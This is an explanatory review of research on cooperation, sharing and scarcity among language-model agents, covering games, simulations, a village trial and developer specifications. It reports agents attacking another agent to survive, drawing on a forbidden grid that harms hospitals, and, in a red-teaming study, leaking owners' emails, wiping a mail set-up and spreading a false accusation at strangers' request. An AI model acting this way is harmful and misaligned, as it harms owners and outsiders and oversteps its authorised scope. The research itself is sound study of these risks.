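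If each player pays a fair share of 20, the group reaches its target and everyone keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). Paying is better for the group only when the risk p is above one half. In an earlier experiment, human groups reached the target in half of games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid much more.

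A version with no risk is more revealing because contributing only wastes the player's units. The fund returns nothing, and there is no disaster to prevent. The table shows each agent's average contribution.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
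| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt said that the group "must" reach its target and called a loss a disaster. Removing this language made little difference. Telling players that only their own payoff mattered almost eliminated the payments by Claude and Gemini. The other two prompts stated no goal for the player, so these models may have taken the group's target as their own. Concern for the other players can't explain the payments, because the payments didn't help them.

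When asked in separate calls whether paying or keeping the money would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually gave the right answer for the level of risk, but in the game they paid about the same at low and high risk.

A habit that works among copies of the same model can also fail when the group includes a different model. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so if the other five players each contributed exactly 20, the fund finished at 118 and missed the target. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed, but groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude agents were better able to cover the shortfall because they tended to contribute slightly more than necessary.

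Huynh and colleagues also simulated what would happen if agents copied the models that earned more. In a population of six, this favoured Qwen, because the player that pays less than others in its group keeps more. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini, which paid exactly its fair share, did best when the risk was moderate or high. They also cite a 2026 study that Vallinder and Hughes worked on, in which selection among individuals made prompts selfish, while selection among groups kept them cooperative.

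### Telling agents what they are to one another

Another way to change behaviour is to tell agents how they feel about their partners. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the fishing game from *Cooperate or Collapse*, with groups of three or five agents sharing the stock of fish. The rules of the game stayed the same, but the prompts described each pair's relation as positive or negative. Depending on the version, the relation concerned how much the agents liked each other, how far they believed each other or how readily they followed each other's suggestions.

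Groups of three generally looked after the stock better when all their relations were positive than when all were negative, and clearly so in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation. But positive relations had mixed effects compared with a prompt that didn't mention relations. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, LLaMA-3.3-70B improved a lot in several versions, and two other models sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

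Telling agents that their relations were neutral also led to different results from saying nothing. An owner who tells an agent that it will be dealing with strangers may therefore change how it behaves, even if the agent could have worked out that they were strangers. When Shen and colleagues had agents debate factual questions, groups with only positive relations were usually less accurate than groups whose prompts didn't mention relations. In some versions, these groups agreed more often but were right less often when they agreed.

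Group names are a weaker kind of relation. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites experiments in which agents with arbitrary group labels favoured their own group, as the agents with tags did in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, but it also cites work that casts doubt on this interpretation. In its own experiments, eight agents in two named groups allocated points over ten rounds. Agents didn't move to a richer group without an invitation, even when moving was free. With weaker models, though, many moved when the richer group invited them first. Some language-model newcomers may therefore need an invitation to join a group, even when they are already free to do so.

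### A village with personal agents

Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a June 2026 trial at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California. Participants set up 239 agents, each working for one person. An agent could recommend events, answer questions and negotiate with other agents about whether their owners should meet.

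In these negotiations, an agent could ask for evidence, suggest a different reason to meet, accept or refuse. A proposal went to the owners only if both agents found a reason to continue. The matching system found 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 opportunities. They accepted 147 and began chatting. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate, although nobody had suggested it.

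The agents had separate owners and often represented people who hadn't met, so in this respect the trial is closer than most of the experiments to an encounter between independent strangers. But the agents mainly shared information, and an introduction was supposed to benefit both sides, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an agent would give up something for a stranger that couldn't repay it. The agents were less cooperative with a shared supply of credits, which they used up as each served its own user.

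Outsiders can check the software that set up the agents, which is public, but they have to rely on the trial's organisers for the account of what happened and on Index Network, the partner that built the matching system, for the matching figures. There was no comparison group without agents, so we can't tell how many of the 147 pairs would have met anyway. Cosmos Institute calls the trial an initial field test and leaves to future research whether such introductions lead to useful relationships. The report of exhausted credits is plausible, but there are no figures for each agent, so a few heavy users could have been responsible.

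### Why the answers differ

The goal in the prompt explains much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues told agents to pursue their own payoff, and most refused to give when nobody else would find out. Tewolde and colleagues gave newer models a similar goal, and they also refused almost every time in games played only once. When the prompt left the goal open, four of the five models Huynh and colleagues tested paid even though they gained nothing. When told that only their own payoff mattered, two of the four almost stopped paying and a third paid much less. But a cooperative goal doesn't guarantee help. Even with one, o3 bargained with information that it could have given away without losing anything.

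The prompt's wording has a less consistent effect. Removing the moral language from the collective-risk game changed little, whereas describing the agents' relations often had a large effect in the fishing game. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models facing a social dilemma fell into two types, self-interested and altruistic. This division persisted under every prompt it tested, so it attributes the difference to the models themselves. Both kinds of result make sense if prompts can shift behaviour, but more easily in some models than in others. Grok 4.20, for example, kept paying nearly everything even when prompted to care only about its own money.

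Newer models aren't necessarily more generous. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as programs, then ran those programs in populations of hundreds. When agents put individual gain ahead of the group, newer models tended to produce worse results for everyone than older ones did, perhaps because they are better at pursuing a selfish goal. That explanation would also fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models gave only when a good reputation was worth having.

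Meeting again can affect whether agents cooperate, but it doesn't determine it. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, cooperation was much higher with fixed partners, but slightly lower on the uneven network. In some of Zhu and colleagues' groups, agents that never met twice cooperated almost fully because others could read about them. Even with the same colleagues for twenty rounds, o3 didn't share freely.

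In nearly all of these experiments, each agent also faced copies of its own model. The failures of groups that combined Gemini and Qwen show that such tests may reveal little about how an agent will behave with one from elsewhere. An owner who wants to know whether an agent will help strangers needs to test it with the prompt it will actually use and with partners that run other models.

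## What happens to sharing when resources run short?

In a shortage, agents are more likely to need help and have less to give. They may share less because each gift becomes a bigger sacrifice. But a shortage may also weaken the agents that exploit others, which could let more cooperative agents survive.

The donation game gives a reason to expect less sharing in a shortage. Suppose a robot with a nearly full battery gives up charge worth 1 to it, and the robot that receives it gains 3. If the donor relies on direct reciprocity, giving is worthwhile when the chance of meeting again is above one third. In a shortage, the same charge may be half of what the donor has left. If it is now worth 2 to the donor, the chance of meeting again has to be above two thirds. That chance also falls, because either robot may run out of energy first. If it would otherwise be 60%, and each robot has an 80%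 chance of lasting until the next meeting, it drops to 38%, so giving is no longer worthwhile. In an experiment by Choudhury and others (2026), favours fell from 86% to 43% and then to none as the researchers cut the helper's turns from 15 to 8 and then to 4.

### How a shortage can protect cooperators

The more hopeful prediction comes from *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2018). In its model, agents have no memory and can't recognise one another, so they can't reciprocate. Each agent holds either one unit of a resource or none, and occasionally receives more units from its surroundings. An agent that already holds a unit when it receives another splits into two copies with one unit each. Random deaths keep the population size constant.

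Every agent inherits one of two strategies. Defectors attack other agents at random and take their units. A defector can attack only while it holds a unit, and each attack has a probability q of using up that unit. Cooperators never attack, but they don't give anything away either, so cooperation in this model only means not stealing.

The outcome depends on q and β, where β is the average number of attacks a defector with a unit makes in the time an agent takes to receive one unit from its surroundings. β is higher when resources are scarcer. The table shows the long-run mix of agents when q is one half, calculated from Requejo and Camacho's equations.

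| β | Cooperators | Defectors able to attack | Defectors without a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 32% | 68% |
| 10 | 13% | 18% | 69% |
| 20 | 33% | 9% | 58% |
| 100 | 49% | 2% | 49% |

When resources are plentiful, defectors eliminate the cooperators. Once β passes about 7.6, some cooperators survive. Their share grows as resources become scarcer but never exceeds about 53%.

Cooperators survive because a shortage makes it harder for defectors to attack. A defector that has lost its unit can't attack until it gets another, which takes longer when resources are scarce. Defectors also rob one another, which leaves even fewer of them able to attack. Eventually, too few can attack to wipe out the cooperators.

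This protection works only if attacking uses up the attacker's own resources. The threshold for β is roughly 1/q³, which is 8 when half of all attacks use up the attacker's unit but 125 when only a fifth do. If attacks never use it up, no shortage is severe enough to save the cooperators. A robot that must drive across a warehouse to take another's charge might fit the model fairly well. A program that sends false requests for help probably wouldn't, since each request uses hardly any resources.

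The result also requires something other than the resource, such as space, to limit the number of agents. In Requejo and Camacho's earlier models, the resource set the population size, and a shortage reduced the number of agents without changing the mix. Requejo and Camacho cite experiments in which cooperative strains of yeast and bacteria survived at low concentrations of glucose. Those results fit the model, but they don't show that a shortage would make any agent more willing to give.

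### Agents that use energy to think

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) studied actual gifts between language-model agents. The agents used energy for every token (a short unit of text) they generated, including during reasoning. Each of the five agents ran a different model. Three models had about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other two had about 8 and 9 billion. Larger models used more energy per token, with the largest using 50% more than the smallest.

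Each simulation lasted up to 30 rounds. Every round offered 12 jobs, multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy depending on difficulty. The agents recommended actions to one another, then each chose to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. A wrong answer earned nothing, and agents that solved the same job split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy was deactivated until another agent donated some.

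Hansen and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in one version and the total energy of all five agents in the other. They ran each version five times, with the same sets of jobs in both.

| Agent | Own energy: rounds active | Own energy: earned per 100 units spent | Group energy: actions that were donations | Group energy: rounds active | Group energy: earned per 100 units spent |
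|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small) | 30.0 | 139 | 29% | 23.8 | 71 |
| 2 (small) | 30.0 | 113 | 3% | 30.0 | 91 |
| 3 (small) | 30.0 | 142 | 9% | 28.8 | 86 |
| 4 (larger) | 14.0 | 55 | 13% | 19.2 | 45 |
| 5 (larger) | 5.2 | 38 | 0% | 10.4 | 36 |

Agents pursuing their own energy never donated. The three small ones stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones ran out of energy in every run. When the goal was the group's energy, the small agents repeatedly revived the larger ones. Agent 1 used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs, while Agent 3 ran out in one. No agent earned as much energy as it spent.

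Agents told to maximise the group's total were effectively a team, so Agent 1's donations are evidence that a language-model agent will risk its own deactivation for a goal in its prompt, but not that it will do so for a stranger. The version with separate goals is closer to a meeting between independent agents, and it produced no gifts.

### Why reviving agents drained the group

The larger agents, 4 and 5, received about 12 donations per run between them, which kept them active for about 10 more rounds in total than when nobody donated. But the three small agents were active for about 7 fewer rounds in total, so the group gained only 3 active rounds out of a possible 150.

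These extra rounds used a lot of energy. Agent 5 earned 36 units for every 100 it spent, so if another agent gave it 100 units and it spent them all, the group lost 64 units. The donor also lost its chance to do a job that round. Agent 1 gained about 50 units per round on average when it worked for itself, so its donation of 100 units may have left the group about 114 units worse off.

Agent 1's spending rose from 127 to 196 units per round although it attempted fewer jobs, which suggests that its spending includes the energy it gave away. If so, its efficiency ratio of 71 exaggerates the group's loss, because the recipient could still use that energy. Total earnings from jobs don't depend on how donations are counted, so they are a better basis for comparison. Multiplying the published averages suggests that the agents earned roughly a fifth less from jobs when they tried to maximise the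 group's energy than when each looked after itself. Donations don't explain the whole difference, because agent 2 also attempted more of the hard jobs, which it usually got wrong.

A group that wants as much energy as possible should revive an agent only if that agent will earn more than it uses. But such agents rarely run out, and in this simulation running out was a sign that an agent used too much energy for the work it did. Risk pooling works when shortages come from bad luck that may not last, but the larger agents here steadily used more energy than they earned. The donors could see each agent's size, energy and actions over the last five rounds, yet they seem to have treated reactivation as valuable without checking whether it would increase the group's energy. Larger models might judge this better.

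### What changed when there were fewer jobs

Hansen and colleagues repeated the experiment several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows how agent 1 behaved when the goal was the group's energy.

| Version | Agent 1's actions that were donations | Runs in which agent 1 was deactivated | Agents that earned more than they spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 2 of 5 | None |
| Six jobs instead of twelve | 24% | 3 of 5 | 2 and 3 |
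| No memory of past rounds | 16% | 2 of 5 | None |
| No recommendations | 13% | 1 of 5 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Same price per token for all | 0% | 0 of 5 | All five |

Halving the number of jobs didn't cause a general collapse. Agents 2 and 3 never ran out of energy and now earned more than they spent. They attempted more hard jobs, solved a larger share of them, and used less energy deciding what to do. Hansen and colleagues cautiously suggest that a shorter list made good jobs easier to spot. The shortage was also fairly mild, since there were still six jobs for five agents.

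Agent 1 donated nearly as often as before and was deactivated in three of the five runs. Agent 3 donated slightly more than before. Despite this help, the larger agents were active for fewer rounds. Fewer opportunities to earn energy therefore didn't make the agents much less generous. Generosity may have become more dangerous for the agent that gave most, but with only five runs, the difference between two deactivations and three could easily be chance.

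In the version with equal token prices, every agent could support itself, none was deactivated, and none donated. Across these versions, agents donated mainly to reactivate others, so they gave most where energy was hardest to keep, even though a gift set the donor back more there. But the agents had been instructed to value the group's total, and they may have miscalculated how much they were giving up.

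When agents pursued their own energy, donations in every version made up no more than 1% of any agent's actions. Hostility was also rare. In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only agent 4 did this, four times, and only when pursuing its own energy. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, so it couldn't earn anything that round.

### When there is no energy left to find

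The agents in the Energy Society could always look for another job. But in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two language-model agents side by side on a grid that contained no energy beyond the 20 units each agent started with. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. An agent could share energy with the other agent, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal.

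Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without stating the number of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials for each combination of model and prompt. The table converts the percentages into counts, assuming six trials.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Attacks when told it was a game | Sharing when told it was a game |
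|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%. The paper's abstract says that attack rates rose above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o's did. Both Gemini models attacked in half of their trials, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were also fairly strong models at the time, never attacked. None of the "mini" models attacked either, so size may matter, though not every large model attacked.

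Adding one sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% (five attacks) to 16.7% (one attack). Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct. Another possibility is that the model was continuing a familiar story about desperate survivors, and the extra sentence prompted a different one. The drop could also be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

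Sharing couldn't help the pair as a whole in this experiment. If both agents stayed still, their 40 units would last for 40 agent-steps, however they divided them. A gift of 5 units would keep the recipient active for five more steps and the donor for five fewer, so b equalled c in the terms of the donation game. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts therefore show that it tended to share, not that sharing was an effective way to deal with a shortage. Sharing could have helped only if one agent had a better chance of being rescued or of finding energy, and neither did.

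An attacker, by contrast, could nearly double its remaining time. Attacking used no resources, so the shortage couldn't stop aggressive agents from attacking as it did in Requejo and Camacho's model.

In a simulation with energy sources, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked only occasionally. This fits the idea that shortage reduces sharing, but the simulation also had many more agents and lasted much longer, so it isn't a controlled comparison. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

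### Gifts that come when nobody needs them

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) is a better comparison because it varied the amount of energy while keeping the other rules the same. Four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns. Each agent used 1 unit per turn and needed about 12.5 units in total. The agents could draw from a shared battery, give one another energy at a discussion table, or take 10 units at a time from a power grid that served homes and hospitals. They were told that taking from the grid was forbidden and harmed people.

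Agents started with 30, 15 or 10 units each, depending on the setting, and the shared battery held the same amount as one agent. In the first two settings, they could survive without taking anything from the battery. In the third, each of the four agents was 2.5 units short, and the battery's 10 units were exactly enough for all of them to survive if each took a quarter.

In the ordinary version, agents hardly ever gave one another energy. Seven of the eleven models made no gifts in any of the three settings. When energy was short, GPT-4o-mini gave most often, averaging 1.6 gifts per run, up from 0.8 when energy was plentiful.

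Four agents that each draw 2.5 units from the battery don't need gifts, so a lack of gifts isn't necessarily a failure to cooperate. But the groups often didn't divide the battery evenly. Groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B rarely touched the forbidden grid, and on average fewer than half of their agents survived. The published totals imply that both used up the whole battery, so there was enough energy for everyone, but it didn't reach all the agents that needed it.

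Gifts could have solved this problem. Suppose two agents draw 5 units each and empty the battery. Each then has 15 units and needs 12.5, while each of the other two is 2.5 units short. If the first two each give away their spare 2.5 units, everyone survives. They would need turns to meet at the table, but an agent uses 1 unit per turn whatever it does.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried telling two of the models, in a few extra lines of the prompt, that an agent would feel guilty after using the forbidden grid, and satisfied and connected to the group after giving or receiving energy at the table. The results table shows the average number of gifts per run over ten runs.

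| Model and prompt | 30 units each | 15 units each | 10 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ordinary prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, added lines | 19.4 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ordinary prompt | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, added lines | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

Qwen's agents gave away energy constantly when all of them had more than twice what they needed. They gave less as supplies fell, and least in the only setting where a gift could save another agent. We would expect this, since giving is a greater sacrifice when supplies are low. However, Gemini's agents gave about as often in a shortage as in abundance, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model, even under the same prompt.

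A more elaborate system reported guilt or satisfaction to the agents only after they had acted. Mohammadi and Yavari say that it increased cooperative behaviour by more than 1,000%, but most of that increase was in messages and invitations. In a shortage, Gemini sent 10.9 of these per run, up from 0.2, while its gifts rose from zero to 2.3, fewer than the 5.5 it gave with the added lines.

Shortage also led some models to do more harm to outsiders. Qwen 2.5 72B used the forbidden grid about 20 times per run when energy was plentiful and 31 times when it was short. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number rose from 25 to 36. The agents didn't need most of this energy, since 36 uses brought in 360 units for a group that lacked only 10.

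### Leaving enough for everyone

When agents draw on a common supply, an agent can also help others by taking less, which leaves more for them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would limit their use of a shared energy reserve when it refilled more slowly.

Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) each managed electricity for one user over 24 rounds. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and had 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so the four users were 11 kWh short in total. The agents could cover the shortfall by requesting electricity from a shared reserve, switching off some appliances or buying power from the grid. The prompt told each agent to keep its own user supplied, but also warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce what was available to everyone later.

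The reserve held up to 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the refill rate and measured how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over the run.

| Most the reserve could replace per round | Combined need | Average shortfall of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 11 kWh | under 1% |
| 10 kWh | 11 kWh | 13% to 36% |
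| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 39% to 58% |

The agents kept the reserve healthy as long as it could meet their needs. Once it couldn't, all three models took too much. In the harshest setting, the reserve fell below its halfway level within five to seven rounds. This made the shortage worse, because a reserve of 15 kWh could replace only about 6.9 kWh per round, compared with 9.17 at 30 kWh. Heavy use also reduced the reserve's capacity.

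To stay within 9.17 kWh, the four agents had to do without 1.83 kWh between them, or about 0.46 kWh each, which is less than 5% of each user's demand at night. A computed plan that served the whole group kept the reserve healthy in every setting.

Self-interest alone could have produced the same restraint. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what agents would do if each cared only about its own supply. Agents that valued each round 5% less than the one before preserved the reserve, while agents that valued it 10% less drained it about as badly as the language models did. The models weren't necessarily impatient, though. They couldn't talk or see what the others had taken, so an agent that held back couldn't know whether anyone else was doing the same.

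### When restraint helps and when it doesn't

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents fish a shared lake for up to 50 rounds. To coordinate, the agents could punish one another at some loss to themselves, see how well others were doing and vote on a common rule. They weren't told how their catches would affect the fish stock and had to work it out from what happened.

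In the harsh version, fish multiplied slowly, and the group could take at most 5% of the lake's capacity each round without shrinking the stock. In the rich version, the group could take up to 15%. Some agents started with an altruistic principle, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved.

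Gupta and colleagues began with agents that followed fixed rules. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the harsh lake, where selfish groups soon used up the fish. In the rich lake, selfish and mixed groups did better because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to feed themselves. Shortage therefore favoured cooperators, as in Requejo and Camacho's model, but here the reason was that selfish agents destroyed their own food supply, and did so fastest when it recovered slowly.

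Language-model agents only partly followed this pattern. In the harsh lake, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting principles. Across all seven models, the share of altruistic agents had no statistically significant effect on survival in the harsh lake (p = 0.106), but the effect differed significantly between models. An altruistic prompt therefore isn't enough if the model can't work out how much restraint the situation requires. In the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, since some altruistic groups caught too little and starved.

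Being able to agree on a limit also seems to matter. Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions. Groups that started out selfish and kept only the vote lasted 38 rounds, longer than when they could also see who was doing well. An agent that can see the most successful fisher may copy it, and in a shortage that fisher may be taking too much.

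## Whose resources may an agent give away, and who can be harmed?

In an experiment, an agent that leaves fish in a shared lake gives up part of its own catch. Outside experiments, agents rarely own anything. The charge in a delivery robot's battery belongs to the company that runs the robot, and a language-model agent uses tokens somebody pays for and files somebody owns. When such an agent helps a stranger, it uses its owner's resources.

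That cost can be much larger than the price of the gift. Suppose a robot gives away a few cents' worth of charge, raising its chance of running out during its next delivery from 5% to 20%. If a failed delivery costs the owner $40, the gift costs the owner about $6 on average, which a robot that counted only the electricity would miss.

The gift can also harm the recipient, since a robot that follows a wrong map may end up further from a charger than where it started. People outside the exchange can be harmed too, like the homes and hospitals that relied on the forbidden power grid in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation. If a gift does h units of harm to outsiders, the total gain is b − c − h, which can be negative even when b is much larger than c. This is most likely when the gift is information, because c is then close to zero. If an agent copies a customer list to a stranger, the customers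 may notice a loss even if the agent's owner does not.

An owner can therefore agree to give away their own battery charge, but can't consent for other people who could be harmed, such as those who have sent the owner emails.

### Agents that helped whoever asked

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents their own email accounts, storage and virtual computers. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, often as strangers, and tried to make them fail.

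The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, including requests that had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner. A stranger who claimed to be short of time pressured one agent into handing over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal an identity number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the email itself.

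Strangers also used up the owners' resources. One stranger asked two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. This probably cost little, but the arrangement had no end date. In another test, agents kept a growing file on their conversations with one researcher, and about ten large emails from her disabled the mail server. The agents didn't warn the owner about the storage they were using.

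In one case, an agent harmed its owner without helping the stranger who made the request. The stranger, a researcher, told the agent a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its entire mail set-up. The owner had to reinstall the set-up, and the email was still on the provider's server.

Some of the harm reached other people and other agents. An agent that had promised a researcher it would leave a chat server stopped answering users who had no part in the dispute. A stranger posing as an agent's owner got it to email all its contacts an invented accusation about a named person. Another stranger persuaded an agent to adopt rules that he could later change, and the agent then shared them with other agents unprompted. This exposed the recipients to rules that an outsider controlled, although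 passing on useful information is normally helpful.

The agents didn't comply with every request. One refused every attempt to make it spread malicious instructions to other agents. Another warned a second agent that a researcher seemed to be manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. The same pair also used what one had learned to work out how the other could download research papers.

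Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, and they gave the agents few restrictions. Most of the strangers were people. An agent that complies with a person's written request would presumably comply with the same request from a program, but the study includes only a few exchanges between agents.

### What developers ask of their models

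In *Claude's Constitution*, which Fortune (2026) reported as new in January, Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. A model's "principals" are those it acts for and takes instructions from, namely Anthropic, the business that deploys the model, and the user. An agent that works for somebody else is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude.

Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to agents whose instructions it doesn't have to follow, as long as they are courteous too. Claude can treat them with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Anthropic wants the same values to guide Claude's dealings with other AI systems. But courtesy uses hardly any resources, so a robot that followed this guidance could be polite to a stranger and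 still refuse to give it any battery charge.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is more specific about spending. A model should treat instructions in tool messages and quoted text as information, unless someone with authority has given them authority. The model must also keep to an agreed scope, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. The scope covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to ask. OpenAI suggests recording a maximum cost and a latest finishing time. It counts even generating text as a possible side effect, because this can use the user's time and money.

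OpenAI also doesn't want a model to try to benefit humanity directly unless someone has instructed it to. A model that gave a stranger its user's computing time out of general goodwill would seem to break this rule. *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list for the August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec don't concern dealings with other agents.

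Anthropic therefore leaves more to the model's judgment, while OpenAI relies more on limits that the user has accepted. Under either approach, an owner who wants an agent to help strangers would do best to authorise that help in advance. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 carried out most of the tasks that a stranger gave them.

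### Visiting programs and their hosts

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that could stop on one computer, move to another with their data and continue there. For example, a shopping program could compare prices by visiting several sellers' computers instead of exchanging many messages over a slow network. Each seller's computer hosted the program, giving it processor time and memory.

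A visiting program could use up the host's processor time, read its files or attack other machines from inside. Hosts used quotas to limit how much a visitor could consume. Telescript, General Magic's language for mobile agents, gave each program a permit that could limit its lifetime, size and total use of resources. Hosts also isolated visitors in what is now usually called a sandbox, where a program can open only the files and connections the host allows. Web browsers still do this when they run a script from a page, so people's computers give processing time to strangers' programs every day, mostly without trouble.

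Protecting the visiting program from its host was harder. A computer normally has to read a program's instructions to run them, so a dishonest seller hosting a shopping program could look up the highest price it was willing to pay, or erase a rival's lower quote. Quotas and isolation don't protect the visitor because the host controls both. The program's owner could ask sellers to sign their quotes, which would reveal any later changes, or send several copies by different routes and compare the results. The safest approach was for the program to carry as little valuable information as possible. Some modern processors can also run a program in a protected area that is hard for the machine's operator to read.

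These methods only partly solve the problem for language-model agents. Shapira and colleagues isolated each agent on a virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, which protected the researchers' personal computers. But the agents needed access to the owner's mail and files to do their work, and strangers could ask for these. A sandbox can't stop an agent from giving away resources it is allowed to use. Time limits work better. OpenAI requires every agreed scope to include a shutdown timer. Such a timer could have ended the nine-day exchange much sooner.

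### When only some people have cooperative agents

An owner may worry that a cooperative agent will mostly benefit people who don't have one. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) studied this in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, using simulated households whose electricity costs more when they use it at the same time.

In their example, two households want to run an appliance at the same hour. If both do, each pays $500 (the prices are unrealistically high). If one waits ten hours, it pays $250 for electricity and suffers $300 worth of inconvenience, for a total of $550. The other pays only $250. Waiting reduces the combined cost from $1,000 to $800, but the household that waits is $50 worse off. If they take turns, each has an average cost of $400.

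The household that waits first therefore loses $50 today and saves $250 the next day, if there is a next day and the other household takes its turn. Waiting first is worthwhile when the chance of another day is above 50/250, or 20%. This is the same condition as for direct reciprocity, with c = 50 and b = 250.

Simulated agents that considered only their own costs often failed to start taking turns, especially when the chance of another day was low. Perera and colleagues added a bonus to the agents' reward. An agent earned the bonus if it had given up a cheaper option to lower prices for others, and both its own cost and the population's were below average. The agent needed only the total demand and the price, not information about what its neighbours wanted. When both sides used the bonus, they learned to take turns even when the chance of another day was barely high enough to make turn-taking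 worthwhile.

If only one side uses the bonus, its agents are more likely to wait first. The table shows what each household saves, compared with never waiting, if one household's cooperative agent always waits. It uses Perera and colleagues' formulas for a case where the chance of another day has to be above 50%.

| Chance of another day | Saving with a cooperative agent | Saving without one |
|---|---|---|
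| 51% | 1% | 49% |
| 60% | 6% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% |
| 95% | 23% | 27% |

Both households gain, but the one without a cooperative agent gains more, and it gets nearly all of the benefit when another day is only just likely enough. Perera and colleagues conclude that early adopters are not at a structural disadvantage. This seems right as long as the other household learns to take its turn. If that household has set a timer and forgotten about it, the cooperative agent waits once, loses $50 in the example above, and then stops waiting. It would lose the same amount with each such neighbour it tried this with.

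The study also involved no real households, and its bonus is a training signal that doesn't reduce anyone's bill. But it isn't necessarily unfair if people without cooperative agents gain more than people who use them. Some may be unable to afford one, and the people who use them are still better off than if nobody had cooperated.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

By taking turns, the two households cut what they pay for electricity from $1,000 to $500, so the suppliers receive less. Spreading out demand also means that the most expensive generators don't have to run, so the saving is not simply a transfer from suppliers to customers.

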